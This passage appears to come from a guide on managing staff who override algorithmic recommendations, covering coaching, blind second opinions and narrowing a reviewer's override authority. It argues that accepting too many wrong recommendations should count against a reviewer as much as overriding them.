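Coaching is cheap and suits a reviewer who doesn't know which of her instincts to trust. The most useful feedback is specific, for instance that she is right one time in four when she overrides because of unease. The figure of 79 is based on the optimistic assumption that she changes her behaviour completely.

Coaching becomes a penalty when managers offer it because someone overrides often, as former naviHealth employees described. Managers should instead offer it in response to errors found in a random sample of decisions, and just as readily to people who accept too many wrong recommendations. Coaching should take place during working hours and stay out of the personnel file. It also shouldn't count toward a warning, because that would make it part of the disciplinary process.

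#### A second opinion

A second opinion suits cases where a mistake would be serious and the first reviewer's evidence is hard to judge. The colleague who gives it should not know who made the first decision or what it was. In the example, the lender pays for 120 extra reviews to avoid six more errors than coaching would. That is poor value for small loans but could be worthwhile in decisions about children at risk.

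If only overrides need a second opinion, each disagreement means extra work for the reviewer, especially when she has to find the colleague herself and the wait counts against her quota. The employer can reduce this burden by having the software route the case and by crediting her for the time. It should also send some agreements to the same colleague. It is better to require a second opinion for certain types of case, such as every loan above a certain size, because the reviewer then can't avoid the check by agreeing.

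#### Narrower authority

Narrowing someone's authority to override is the most serious of these measures and needs the strongest evidence. Suppose second reviewers find that only two of an officer's eight overrides on business loans were right. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 59 percent, so her overrides might still do more good than harm. If ten of 40 were right, the range would be about 14 to 40 percent. The lender could then be fairly confident that it would do better without those overrides, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad.

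Even then, the limit should cover only the cases the officer handles badly, since she may handle others well, as the car parts merchants did with new products. Before blaming her, the lender should also check whether the model, the screen or the caseload explains her errors. It should also set a date to test her again.

An employer that narrows the authority only of people who override is penalizing disagreement. A loan officer who accepts most of the wrong recommendations on business loans should also lose the right to close those cases without a colleague, because she is just as unsafe to leave alone with them. The same rule should apply to dismissal. A hospital that would fire a nurse for overriding an alert without looking at the patient should be prepared to fire one who accepted an alert without looking.
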